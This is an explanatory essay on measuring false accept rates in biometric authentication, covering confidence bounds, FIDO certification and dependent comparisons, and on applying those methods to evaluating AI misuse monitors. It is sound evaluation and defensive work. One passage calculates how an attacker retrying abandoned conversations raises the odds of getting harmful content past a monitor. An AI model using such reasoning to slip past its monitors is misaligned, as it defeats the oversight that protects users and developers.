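# How authentication engineering measures false accept rates and what AI monitoring can borrow

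## False accepts, misses and thresholds

Biometric authentication automatically checks a person's claimed identity against a measurable trait, usually a fingerprint, a face or an iris. Payment-fraud detection automatically checks card payments and transfers for signs that someone other than the owner is spending the money. Nearly all the cases they handle are honest, and both are worth having only if they stop most of the rest. Biometric engineers have been working out how to measure this for about half a century. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters, ISO standard update coming* mentions a 1977 paper from the US National Bureau of Standards that dealt with evaluating automated identification.

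An AI monitor is any automated check that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags those that look harmful. Some monitors are small classifiers; others are language models instructed to look for, say, help with a cyberattack. Their developers, like the makers of fingerprint readers, need to know how often the wrong thing gets through, and biometrics has an older and more settled vocabulary for describing this.

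### From a score to a decision

When someone enrols in a fingerprint system, the system reads the finger and stores a template, a compact record of its measured features. When a person later claims to be the enrolled user and puts a finger on the sensor, software extracts the same kind of features from the new reading, compares them with the template and produces a number called the comparison score. The system then declares a match or a non-match depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) describe this process in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*. A higher score usually means greater similarity, though ISO/IEC (2022), the standards bodies that maintain the field's official vocabulary, note that it need not.

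Two readings of one finger are never identical, because skin dries out and people press at different angles. Readings from two different people, meanwhile, sometimes look rather alike. So the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs overlap, and any threshold leaves some pairs on the wrong side. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of single comparisons between two samples from the same person that the system wrongly declares a non-match. For a threshold τ, NIST's *MINEX III Report Card* (2026), part of a fingerprint test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs continuously, computes them by plain counting:

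FMR(τ) = different-person comparisons scoring τ or more ÷ all different-person comparisons

FNMR(τ) = same-person comparisons scoring below τ ÷ all same-person comparisons

The same τ stands in both lines, and that is why the two errors trade against each other. Raising it turns some false matches into correct rejections and, by the same movement, turns some correct matches into false non-matches. The card gives the figures for one commercial matcher, which NIST tested on index fingerprints collected at US ports of entry:

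| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 1% | 0.188% |
| 15.7 | 0.1% | 0.331% |
| 28.3 | 0.01% | 0.55% |

From the top row to the bottom, false matches become a hundred times rarer and false non-matches about three times as common. That is a good trade for this matcher, but lowering both rates at once requires a better matcher or better readings. Mansfield and Wayman point out that stricter quality control on the readings makes the system refuse more of them outright.

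The threshold at which a system runs is called its operating point, and it determines both error rates. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government's rules for logging in to its systems, that the choice of threshold usually favours a low false match rate (FMR), because a rejected user can try again or log in another way. The guidelines require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. A detection error trade-off curve shows the whole range of choices by plotting one error rate against the other as the threshold moves. NIST's Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can replace that curve.

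### Attempts and transactions

FMR and FNMR count single comparisons, but a person at a locked phone usually gets more than one try. An attempt is one presentation of the finger or face that leads to a comparison. A transaction is the whole sequence of attempts, ending when the system accepts or rejects the identity claim. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions with a false claim that end in acceptance, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of transactions with a true claim that end in rejection. The number of attempts allowed in a transaction is a design choice. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rulebook of an industry body that certifies login technology, lets the vendor set the maximum but requires it to stay fixed throughout the test.

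The step from FMR to FAR is short. Suppose a system accepts the claim as soon as any one of k attempts matches. An impostor then fails only by failing every time. One attempt fails with probability 1 − FMR, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − FMR)^k, and

FAR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^k

For small rates this is close to k × FMR. Temoshok and colleagues allow five consecutive failures before the system must impose delays, and 50 before it must switch the biometric off. The limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system also has adequate detection of fakes. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an impostor has about 1 chance in 2,000 of being accepted within five attempts, about 1 in 1,000 within 10, and very nearly 1 in 100 within 100. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a stranger who keeps pressing the same finger on the same sensor gets similar scores each time, so the formula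 overstates that person's chance of being accepted.

Retries help honest users by the same arithmetic. With an FNMR of 5%, three independent attempts all fail only 0.0125% of the time. Allowing more attempts therefore works much like lowering the threshold. A vendor who quotes FMR for security and FRR for convenience is mixing a per-attempt rate with a per-transaction rate, and both choices make the product look better.

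Unreadable samples also make FAR and FRR differ from FMR and FNMR. The failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of attempts in which the sensor gets no usable image. For a simple one-attempt system, Mansfield and Wayman give FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA) and FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR. The system rejects anyone whose sample it can't read, so failures to acquire lower FAR and raise FRR.

By convention, these figures describe zero-effort impostors, people who make no attempt to imitate the person whose record the system compares them with. The FIDO Alliance warns that FAR does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the main testing standard, excludes deliberate subversion from its scope, so masks and artificial fingerprints need separate tests.

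### An AI monitor in the same terms

Most monitors also produce a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, with language models that rate text for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Each method scores the record of an interaction chunk by chunk. After an adjustment for whether the user or the model produced each chunk, the highest chunk score becomes the score of the whole record, and the monitor flags the record if that score reaches a threshold. The experimenters set the threshold using only harmless records, so that the monitor flags 1% or 5% of them.

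The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Machine-learning papers mostly report recall, also called the true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. They call the false alarm rate the false positive rate.

The words "positive" and "negative" can be confusing when comparing these two fields. A fingerprint system grants access when it finds a match, so a false accept is a false positive, meaning the software found a match where it should not have. A monitor looks for harm and blocks what it detects, so its dangerous error is a false negative. Both errors let through something the system should have stopped, which is what matters for the comparison.

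The same confusion arose long ago in biometrics. Some systems check that a person is not yet in a database, for instance to keep anyone from enrolling twice for a welfare benefit. In these systems a match leads to refusal, so a false non-match accepts someone who is already enrolled. At a workshop covered by Biometric Update, Jim Wayman, co-author of the 2002 guide, said that the meanings of "false acceptance" and "false rejection" depend on the claim the person makes. A monitor is much more like the welfare check than the phone lock, because every message is implicitly presented as harmless.

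| Authentication | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Impostor | Harmful item |
| Genuine user | Harmless item |
| Attempt | Message |
| Transaction | Conversation or task |
| False accept | Miss |
| False accept rate | Miss rate |
| False reject | False alarm |

At a phone lock, a failed reading counts against the claimant. Mansfield and Wayman note that in a system that looks for reasons to refuse, such as the welfare check, a failed reading may let the claim through, depending on policy. An AI monitor can have the same problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports that three of its language-model classifiers returned no score for some chunks, in the worst case 394 of 116,589. One of its analyses counts a missing score as no flag, which is accurate if the deployed monitor would also have let the chunk pass.

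The row for attempts also needs care. A phone lock admits an impostor who succeeds once in k attempts, while a monitor marks a whole conversation if it flags any one of k messages. Longer conversations therefore give the monitor more chances both to catch harm and to raise a false alarm. If the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and errs independently on each, it flags 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, of harmless 50-message conversations. Setting the threshold on whole records accounts for this effect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets aside a tenth of its harmless records and picks a threshold that the highest score in each record stays under for 90% of them. It then reports the false alarm rate that this threshold produces on the remaining harmless records.

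The formula for repeated attempts also applies when an attacker abandons a flagged conversation and opens a new one. If a monitor misses 5% of harmful conversations, an attacker who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the tries are independent and nobody closes the account in the meantime.

### How common the harmful cases are

FAR and the miss rate are both conditional rates. FAR is the share of impostor transactions that the system accepts, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor fails to flag. Neither gives the number of errors in a day's use, because that number also depends on how many impostor transactions or harmful items occur. For example, a phone that only its owner touches has no false accepts, even if its sensor is poor.

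Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful conversations, flags 1% of harmless ones, and reads a million conversations a week. If 100 of them are harmful, it misses about 5. If 10,000 are harmful, the same monitor misses about 500. The reviewers' work changes too, because the share of flags that are correct rises from about 95 of 10,100 (less than 1%) to about 9,500 of 19,400 (nearly half).

A developer who knows of few misses may therefore have a good monitor or just few attackers, and can't tell which from the count. The makers of a test set, by contrast, choose how many harmful cases it contains. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which re-examines guardrails that judge an AI agent's behaviour by its textual similarity to known examples, uses 1,495 cases that should be caught and 1,500 legitimate ones. Such an even mix is sensible for estimating the two conditional rates, but it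 would be a very poor guide to what share of flags will be correct in live traffic, where harmful cases are far rarer.

### Why a miss rate needs its false alarm rate

A monitor can achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing. A miss rate quoted alone therefore doesn't show whether the monitor raises too many false alarms to be practical. Authentication engineers avoid this problem by reporting both error rates together. The FIDO Alliance requires testers to report the false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) at the same threshold, and NIST reports fingerprint results as the false non-match rate (FNMR) at a stated maximum false match rate (FMR).

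NIST takes the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) a matcher can reach without exceeding the ceiling on its false match rate (FMR). This penalises matchers that produce only a few distinct scores. When many pairs tie on one score, the threshold must admit all of them or none, so the matcher may have to operate well below the permitted FMR. Language models that rate harmfulness in whole numbers have the same problem, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* notes that ties can leave part of the false alarm allowance unused.

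The rates must also come from the threshold the system actually applies. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* re-examined public software that had estimated its rates by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points on a curve. For one simple classifier, this gave a false alarm rate of 50%, while counting the decisions gave 23 in 1,500, about 1.5%. Counting changed the false alarm rate in 19 of the 21 configurations checked.

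Summary scores that average over all thresholds can also hide how a monitor performs at any one of them. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents, and on one dataset its best-placed monitor reached an AUROC of 0.957. With the threshold set to keep false alarms within 5%, that monitor caught 64% of harmful cases, and within 10% it caught 74%. Both results fell short of the 80% the experiment required. On another dataset, a threshold with a looser guarantee caught 81%, but it flagged 11.4% of harmless cases, above the 10% limit.

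## What few or no observed errors can prove

Every error rate measured in a test is an estimate from a limited number of trials. When errors are rare, the estimate may rest on only a few errors, or none. A fingerprint matcher that makes no false accepts in 300 trials has an observed false accept rate (FAR) of 0%, but that is not a good reason to believe its true rate is zero. A matcher that wrongly accepts one impostor in 200 would also get through 300 trials without an error about 22% of the time. A tester can work out how high the true rate could be before a result with no errors becomes implausible.

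### No errors at all

Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. Each trial goes by without an error with probability 1 − p, so N trials in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability shrinks as p grows. The tester picks a confidence level C, say 95%, and looks for the p at which a clean test would happen only 1 − C of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

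p ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ N

If a test of N independent samples produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/N at 95% confidence, which biometric testers call the Rule of 3, and 1.61/N at 80%. Mansfield and Wayman give the example of 300 independent samples with no errors, which puts the error rate at 1% or less with 95% confidence, or at 0.54% or less with 80% confidence. They also offer 2/N for 90% confidence, but this bound is too low because the numerator should be 2.30.

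The resulting p is the upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still compatible with the test result at the stated confidence level. The confidence level applies to the procedure, so a tester who always uses 95% bounds will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular matcher with a 1% bound has a 95% probability of an error rate below 1%. That probability also depends on how good such matchers usually are.

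The same equation gives the size of test needed to support a claim:

| Rate to be supported | Error-free trials, 80% confidence | Error-free trials, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 |

The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors as to fingerprint matching. If a monitor flags all 50 harmful conversations in a test set, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

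### One error or more

A single error rules out the zero-error formula, but the reasoning behind it still works. The tester now asks how high p could be before a result this good, x errors or fewer, becomes implausible. The upper bound is the p that solves

Σ (k from 0 to x) [N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k) = 1 − C

This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. When x is 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation above. For larger x, statistical software solves the equation numerically.

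If a test of 300 trials produces one false accept, the observed rate is 0.33%. At 95% confidence, the upper bound p on the true rate solves (1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05, which gives 1.57%. At 80% confidence, the bound is 0.995%. The test therefore barely supports a claim of "below 1%" at 80% confidence and doesn't support it at 95%.

When errors are rare, the bound is close to a fixed number divided by N:

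| Errors observed | Divide by N at 80% | Divide by N at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 6.30 |
| 5 | 7.91 | 10.51 |
| 10 | 13.65 | 16.96 |

With one error, the 95% bound is nearly five times the observed rate. With ten errors it is 1.7 times.

A simpler textbook method adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. It fails badly here, because with no observed errors the estimated standard error is also zero, which makes the upper bound 0%. Biometric iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, a guide to evaluating biometric products under the international Common Criteria security scheme, acknowledges published criticism of the interval formulas in the ISO/IEC testing standard and lets developers use other methods if they explain their choice.

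### The Rule of 30

An upper bound is enough to show whether an error rate is acceptably low. Estimating the rate itself, for example to compare two products, requires observing more errors. Mansfield and Wayman cite a rule proposed by George Doddington, a speech-recognition researcher, that a test must produce at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate.

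The rule follows from how much a count of rare events varies. In N independent trials, each with error probability p, the number of errors averages Np, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). A test that produces E errors therefore has a standard deviation of roughly √E, or 1/√E as a fraction of E. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. Setting 1.645/√E equal to 0.3 gives E = 30.07. N does not appear in this equation, so precision depends on the number of errors observed. Getting within 50% takes 11 errors. Getting within 10% takes 271 by this approximation, while Mansfield and Wayman give 260.

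The number of trials a test needs is 30 divided by the expected error rate. A false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1% requires 3,000 genuine trials, and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% requires 30,000 impostor trials. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 300,000 trials, ten times as many as under the Rule of 3.

Mansfield and Wayman point out that 30,000 strictly independent impostor trials would require 30,000 impostors. Testers instead test a smaller group repeatedly. Mansfield and Wayman call both rules over-optimistic because repeated trials on the same people are not independent. They also warn that once a test passes a certain size, bias in the choice of volunteers or surroundings causes more error than chance does, and more trials of the same kind won't reduce that bias.

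Both rules appear in the international testing standard. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 19795.1:2022* (2022), an identical national edition, places them under a heading that limits them to independent, identically distributed comparisons. A revision of the standard was at the draft stage in April (ISO/IEC, 2026).

### FIDO certification as a decision rule

The FIDO Alliance uses the upper bound to decide who passes. A login product meets the FAR requirement only if the upper bound at 80% confidence is below the limit. An observed rate below the limit is not enough. The limits depend on the level of certificate:

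| Level | People tested | FAR limit | FRR limit | Vendor's own FAR claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | Mandatory, 1 in 10,000 or better |
| 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | Optional |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in how well the product must resist fake fingers and faces. These figures come from the criteria table in the rules. A later passage in the rules gives Level 1+ the 1% limit and Level 2 the 0.01% limit, but the Level 2 figure can't be right, because a 25-person test is far too small to support it.

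If the laboratory sees no false accepts, it applies the zero-error formula and counts each pair of people once. Twenty-five people make 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs, and 1.61/300 is 0.54%, which is below the 1% limit. The larger crew of 245 makes 29,890 pairs, which lowers the bound to about 0.0054%. The FIDO Alliance notes that 180 people are enough for the 0.01% limit at 80% confidence. With 245 people, a test with no false accepts very nearly supports the 0.01% limit at 95% confidence as well.

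If there are false accepts, the laboratory estimates the bound by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling its own results. The Alliance simulated this for 245 people who each enrol once and make five verification transactions. Comparing every transaction with everyone else's template gives 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons. At exactly 1 in 10,000, such a test would produce about 30 false accepts on average. The simulation scattered errors at random and recorded how many brought the upper bound to the limit. The last column adds what the exact binomial bound would allow if all the comparisons were independent:

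| Confidence | Errors in simulation | Observed FAR | Errors under exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 27 | 1 in 11,000 | 26 |
| 80% | 23 | 1 in 13,000 | 24 |
| 95% | 17 | 1 in 18,000 | 20 |

A product with 28 false accepts would fail at all three confidence levels, even though its observed rate of about 1 in 10,700 would be better than the limit. At 80%, the level that determines whether a product passes, the observed rate has to be better than the limit by nearly a quarter.

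### What 80% confidence concedes

A product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit should fail, but it passes 20% of the time in the smallest zero-error test that supports the limit at 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, it passes 5% of the time. A product with twice the permitted rate passes 4% of the time (0.2 squared) in the 80% test and 0.25% of the time (0.05 squared) in the 95% test.

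Bad products are less likely to pass a larger test, even at the same confidence level. In a test with 298,900 independent comparisons, a product with twice the allowed false accept rate would average about 60 false accepts and would almost never have 23 or fewer.

The argument for using 80% confidence instead of 95% is that fewer good products fail. If any error means failure, a product with half the permitted error rate passes about 45% of the time at 80% confidence and 22% at 95%. To pass nine times out of ten, a product needs a true rate about 15 times below the limit at 80%, or 28 times below it at 95%. The FIDO Alliance assumes that vendors aim well below the limit for this reason, and says that its requirements take this into account. That assumption seems fair for a vendor who expects a single test, but the test does not check it.

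Some of the smaller tests seem to have been sized to pass at 80% confidence. The Alliance also certifies software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The higher level of that certification sets a FAR limit of 1 in 3,000, or 0.0333%, and requires 100 people, who make 4,950 pairs. If the test finds no false accepts, the upper bound on the FAR is 0.0325% at 80% confidence, just within the limit. At 95% confidence, the bound would be 0.061% and the same result would fail.

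Biometric iTC's worked example instead uses 95% confidence for a FAR of 0.01% and 80% for a false reject rate (FRR) of 5%. It makes sense to demand more certainty about the error that lets strangers in. Yet the example needs only 174 people, fewer than the 245 in the FIDO test, because it counts A's finger against B's template and B's finger against A's template as two trials. Biometric iTC permits this if the matching algorithm treats the two differently. That gives 174 × 173 = 30,102 trials. Counted once per pair, the same people give 15,051 trials, and a test with no false accepts supports a FAR of 0.0107% at 80% confidence, which narrowly misses the FIDO limit. A confidence level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester counted as a trial.

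### A reported rate of 0%

The testing company Fime (2025) announced in January that a fingerprint product from the Taiwanese firm Elan Microelectronics had earned a Level 2 certificate. Fime reported a FAR of 0% against a benchmark of 1% and an FRR of 3.6% against a benchmark of 7%, and described the results as far better than required. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* repeated the figures. Neither account gives the number of people or comparisons behind the FAR, so a reader can't interpret the 0%.

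The minimum for this level is 25 people and 300 pairs. If Fime tested the minimum, its error-free result supports a FAR of at most about 0.54% at 80% confidence, or 1% at 95%. The 0.54% figure is then the one to compare with the 1% benchmark, which is a little under twice as high.

The crew may have been small. The current rules call for ten genuine transactions per person, which makes 250 for a crew of 25, and 9 rejections in 250 is exactly 3.6%. But 18 in 500 is also 3.6%, so this is only a hint. The full report would settle the question, but FIDO Alliance rules allow only the vendor to release it to outsiders.

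Elan's sensor passed the required test, and its true FAR may be far below 0.54%, but a test on 25 people is too small to show that.

For products at this level, the vendor attests to the lower figure of 1 in 10,000. It runs its own test on at least 245 people, at the same threshold as in the laboratory, and submits a report. The laboratory checks that the report follows the required procedure and supports the claim. The average FAR across the laboratory's own resampled results must also be no higher than the vendor's figure.

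Under this comparison, a single false accept can be enough to reject a claim, but seeing none is only weak evidence for it. Twenty-five people with ten transactions each give 25 × 24 × 10 = 6,000 comparisons, so one false accept means an observed rate of 1 in 6,000, which fails a claim of 1 in 10,000. With no false accepts, the observed rate is zero, which is consistent with any claim. If the true FAR were 0.1%, ten times the claimed rate, the laboratory would still see no false accepts in 300 independent pairs 74% of the time. The repeated transactions improve its chances of detecting the higher rate, by an amount that depends on how much one person's readings vary.

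Vendors may claim rates as low as 1 in 100,000, for which the Alliance requires 775 people. That is only about 3.2 times as many people as it requires for 1 in 10,000, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people.

They have a practical reason to do so. A phone that accepts any of several enrolled fingers gives an impostor several templates to match. The FIDO Alliance calculates the combined rate with the formula for repeated attempts, counting fingers instead of attempts, and caps it at 1 in 10,000. An attested FAR of 1 in 10,000 therefore allows one finger, 1 in 25,000 allows two, and 1 in 100,000 allows ten. So the number of fingers a certified product may enrol depends on a rate the vendor measured itself.

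### Trying again

All these calculations assume the product is tested only once. A product exactly at the limit passes a zero-error test at 80% confidence 20% of the time. It fails three independent tests in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%, so it has a 49% chance of passing at least one. With ten tests, that chance rises to 89%. At 95% confidence, the chance of passing at least one of three tests is 14%.

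This can happen even when the vendor is honest. It is normal for a company to fail a test, make a change it believes will help, and return for another. But if the change made no difference, the retest is just another chance to pass by luck, and the laboratory computes the new bound as though the earlier test had never happened.

One remedy is to pool the results. Suppose each test has 161 independent pairs, the first two tests produce two false accepts each, and the third produces none. The third test alone supports a rate below 1% at 80% confidence. Pooled, the three tests give 4 errors in 483 pairs and an upper bound of about 1.4%, so the product fails. Pooling is only fair if the product stayed essentially the same between tests.

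Another remedy is to raise the confidence level in advance. To keep the chance of a lucky pass at 20% over three tries, each test needs about 93% confidence, which takes 64% more error-free trials. Both remedies require someone to know how many tests there were. The FIDO Alliance is well placed to know this because laboratories must send it their reports, but a buyer who sees only the certificate is not.

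### Fixing the threshold first

The vendor chooses the threshold for a FIDO test and must not change it until the test is over. Suppose a laboratory instead collected 300 independent impostor scores and then set the threshold just above the highest. The observed FAR would be 0% for any matcher, even a useless one that also rejected nearly all its genuine users at that threshold. The observed rate is correct on average over many tests if the threshold is fixed in advance, but this procedure always makes it too low. The true rate at the chosen threshold averages 1 in 301, or 0.33%.

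The zero-error bound holds even if the vendor chooses the threshold after seeing the scores. Raising a threshold can only reduce the number of false accepts, so the chance that any setting with a true rate above p produces no false accepts in all 300 scores is still no more than (1 − p)^300. The bound no longer holds when the vendor can also adjust other things after seeing the results, such as the number of attempts and the version of the matcher, because each new combination is another chance to pass by luck, much as in retesting. A developer who tries twenty prompts for an AI monitor on one test set and reports the best has the same problem. The misuse-monitoring benchmark described earlier avoids part of this problem by setting its threshold on separate records.

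Mansfield and Wayman also note that users respond to rejection, so a strict threshold encourages them to place their fingers carefully and a lenient one lets them get sloppy. Scores collected at one threshold may therefore misrepresent what would happen at another. Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to consult the vendor and set both the decision and image-quality thresholds before collecting data.

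## Why repeated comparisons are not independent tests

At its stricter levels, the FIDO test gets 29,890 trials from 245 people by comparing each person with every other and counting each pair once. If there are no false accepts, the laboratory applies the Rule of 3 as though the pairs were independent.

The comparisons are not independent because each person appears in 244 of them, and each pair shares a member with 486 others. If one person's fingerprint has few distinctive features, it is more likely to match everyone else's. One such person can cause many false accepts, and a test crew without one may produce none, however many pairs it makes.

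The test may also use fewer than 245 people. The FIDO Alliance lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as separate test subjects, as long as the crew has at least 123 people. Two fingers from each of 123 people make 30,012 pairs, even though the laboratory never compares a person's fingers with each other.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

How much this matters depends on how much people differ. George Doddington, who proposed the Rule of 30, investigated this with colleagues for software that recognises people by their voices. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, gave the different kinds of speaker animal names:

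- Sheep are the majority, and the system handles them normally.
- Goats are hard to recognise, so they cause a disproportionate share of false non-matches.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, meaning that a randomly chosen stranger is unusually likely to match their record.
- Wolves are good at imitating, meaning that their speech is unusually likely to match other people's records.

A wolf in this sense is a zero-effort impostor who happens to sound like many other people and need not be trying to deceive anyone.

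The recordings came from telephone calls in NIST's 1998 speaker recognition evaluation. To avoid mistaking differences between handsets for differences between speakers, the researchers kept only women using one type of microphone. That left 535 same-speaker trials. For different-speaker trials, they reran one system, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, on every combination, which gave 399,462 trials among 240 speakers. They tested whether scores depended on who was speaking. One test ranked all the scores and added up the ranks for each speaker. If speakers were alike, the totals would differ only by chance. The tests rejected that possibility at the 1% significance level for goats, lambs and wolves.

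The paper reports that the most goat-like quarter of speakers caused three quarters of the false non-matches, but this is weaker evidence than the rank tests. It covers only 39 speakers and probably rests on about five errors, since the threshold was one at which 1% of the 535 same-speaker trials failed. The paper also ranked speakers using the same scores that determined the errors, which by itself would produce some concentration.

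Doddington and colleagues cite a more worrying result for false accepts from the previous year's evaluation. With the false non-match rate (FNMR) held fixed, the false match rate varied by a factor of nine across random selections of speakers. A laboratory with one crew tests only one such selection.

Any lasting difference between people, whatever its cause, makes the pairs that share a person dependent. Doddington and colleagues doubted that speakers fall into distinct classes and thought a continuum more likely. They also allowed that some of the differences might come from something associated with the speaker, such as the type of phone, and not from the voice. The pairs would still be dependent in both cases.

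Later researchers extended the menagerie to other biometrics and added more animals. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) lists chameleons, who are easy to recognise and to imitate; phantoms, who are hard to recognise or imitate; doves, who are easy to recognise and hard to imitate; and worms, who are hard to recognise and easy to imitate. But membership of these groups is rather unstable. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), which studied iris images, found that the boundaries between the original four groups are blurred, and that a person's group depends partly on the recognition system's settings. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) also describes the phenomenon as unstable. It labels the 15 people out of 568 with the highest impostor scores as wolves and lambs, a rule that would find wolves in any population. A laboratory therefore can't identify the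 wolves once and recruit accordingly, because different people may be wolves for a new matcher.

### One wolf in 500

Suppose one person in 500 falsely matches 2.5% of everyone else, and no other pairs match falsely. About 2 pairs in 500 include such a person, so the false match rate across all pairs is 2/500 × 2.5%, or 1 in 10,000. With one attempt per transaction, a product with this rate is exactly at the FIDO limit.

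The probability that a crew of 245 includes no such person is (499/500)^245, or 61%. If it includes one, the probability that all 244 of that person's comparisons are error-free is only 0.2%. The whole test therefore has about a 61% probability of showing no errors. If the pairs were independent, that probability would be (1 − 0.0001)^29,890, or 5%.

A product at the limit should pass a test at 80% confidence no more than 20% of the time, but this one passes at least 61% of the time. When the sample includes a wolf, the observed false accept rate rises to about 0.02% on average and the product usually fails, so the result depends on who was recruited. If being a wolf depends on the person rather than the individual finger, testing 123 people with two fingers each raises the chance of a clean test to 78%.

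Applying the Rule of 3 to pairs therefore gives too low a bound on the FAR here. For this kind of product, a test of 245 people with no false accepts shows at 80% confidence that wolves make up no more than about 0.66% of the population, which puts the FAR at 0.033% or less. The FIDO Alliance calculates 0.0054%, about a sixth of that.

### The case for counting pairs

The example is extreme, since it blames every error on 0.2% of the population. The table keeps the FAR at 1 in 10,000 and spreads the errors more or less widely:

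| Error-prone people | Share of others each falsely matches | Chance that 245 people show no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.25% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 500 | 2.5% | 61% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 25% | 95% |

At 80% confidence, the rule holds as long as the chance in the last column stays below 20%. It therefore holds even with quite a lot of inequality, but only because the FIDO Alliance requires more people than it needs by its own arithmetic. With 180 people, the minimum needed to support the limit if pairs are independent, the product in the second row would pass 27% of the time.

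The best defence of full cross-comparison is that using only independent pairs is worse. Mansfield and Wayman point out that n people yield only n/2 independent impostor pairs, since nobody may appear twice. A test crew of 245 would therefore supply 122. In the wolf example, those pairs would show an error, and so catch the product, about 1% of the time, compared with 39% for full cross-comparison. Supporting the 0.01% limit with independent pairs would take more than 32,000 people. Mansfield and Wayman see little reason to discard the dependent comparisons, because using them all gives a more precise estimate.

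Some evidence also suggests that dependence does little harm at low error rates. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested several kinds of confidence interval on police mugshots, drawing 50 people at a time. At FARs of 0.1% and 1%, even the interval that ignores dependence contained the true rate about as often as it should.

That seems a good enough reason to keep comparing everyone with everyone. But calling 0.0054% an upper confidence bound needs a qualification, because the figure depends on errors being spread fairly evenly across people, and a test with no errors can't show whether they are.

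### Counting people in the variance

If a test does produce errors, the tester can measure how unevenly they fall. The simplest case is false non-matches, where each trial involves one person. Suppose n volunteers make m attempts each, and their personal error rates have mean ρ and variance σ². Mansfield and Wayman give the variance of the observed rate as

V = σ²/n + (ρ(1 − ρ) − σ²)/(mn)

More attempts shrink only the second term. The first, which comes from differences between people, shrinks only with more people. Now let r = σ²/(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. The formula becomes

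V = [ρ(1 − ρ)/(mn)] × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The left-hand factor is the variance that mn independent trials would have. The right-hand factor is the design effect, which measures how much dependence inflates that variance. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which equals the total number of attempts when r is 0 and only the number of people when r is 1.

Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take the same effort, one with 200 volunteers who make six attempts each and one with 240 who make a single attempt. If the correlation between attempts by the same volunteer is r = 0.1, the first test's 1,200 attempts are equivalent to 1,200/1.5, or 800, independent ones. That test provides more information than the second as long as r is below 0.8. Repeated attempts are therefore worth collecting, but a tester shouldn't count them as independent.

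False matches are harder, because each comparison involves two people and either may be unusual. For a group of G people who are all compared with each other, the variance formula in Fogliato and colleagues implies a design effect of 1 + 2(G − 2)r, where r is now the correlation between two pairs that share a person. With 245 people, each pair shares a person with 2(G − 2) = 486 other pairs. In the wolf example, r is only about 0.012, yet the design effect is 7, so the 29,890 pairs give about as much information as 4,250 independent ones.

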